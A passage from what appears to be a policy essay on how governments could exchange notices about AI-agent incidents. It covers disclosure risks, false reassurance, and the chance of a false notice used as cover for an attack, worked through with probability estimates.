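A government may be unwilling to warn a rival about an unrepaired fault, because the notice would show the recipient where to attack. China has required software makers since 2021 to report newly found vulnerabilities to the government within two days, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers may have benefited from the rule. American officials would therefore hesitate to describe a flaw in software that both countries use, and Chinese officials have similar reasons to distrust the NSA. Sending only the addresses and behaviour to look for would lower this risk, but the recipient might then be unable to protect itself against the same fault.

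A country can also be punished for being open. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned travellers from southern Africa. If a country responded to notices of AI incidents by sanctioning the company involved, it would probably receive few more.

The second objection is that a notice could falsely reassure A. If B's notice explains part of an outage, A's officials may stop investigating even though an intruder caused the rest. Overconfidence in the channel can also have the opposite effect and lead officials to treat silence as evidence of an attack. In the version of the example where the payments company is based in B, suppose A puts the chance of an attack by B at 36 per cent. B would manage to send a notice by evening after one accident in five, and would send a false one after one attack in twenty.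 If no notice has come by evening, the chance of an attack rises only to 40 per cent. But if A's officials believe that B would report nine accidents in ten by then, they will put it at 84 per cent. Governments should therefore use exercises to find out how often notices arrive in time, and tell their leaders.

An attacker could also disrupt A's payments and then use a notice as cover, reporting that a company's agents had malfunctioned. With the figures above, a notice would lower A's estimate of an attack from 36 to 12 per cent. If B learned to send false notices after attacks as often as it sends true ones after accidents, a notice would be worth no more than a bare denial.

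As with a denial, the best protection against a false notice is to attach obligations that a guilty sender would not want to meet. B would have to stop the agents, preserve the records and help repair the damage, whatever the cause. These obligations would come too late if B had only wanted to stop A's tankers for an afternoon.
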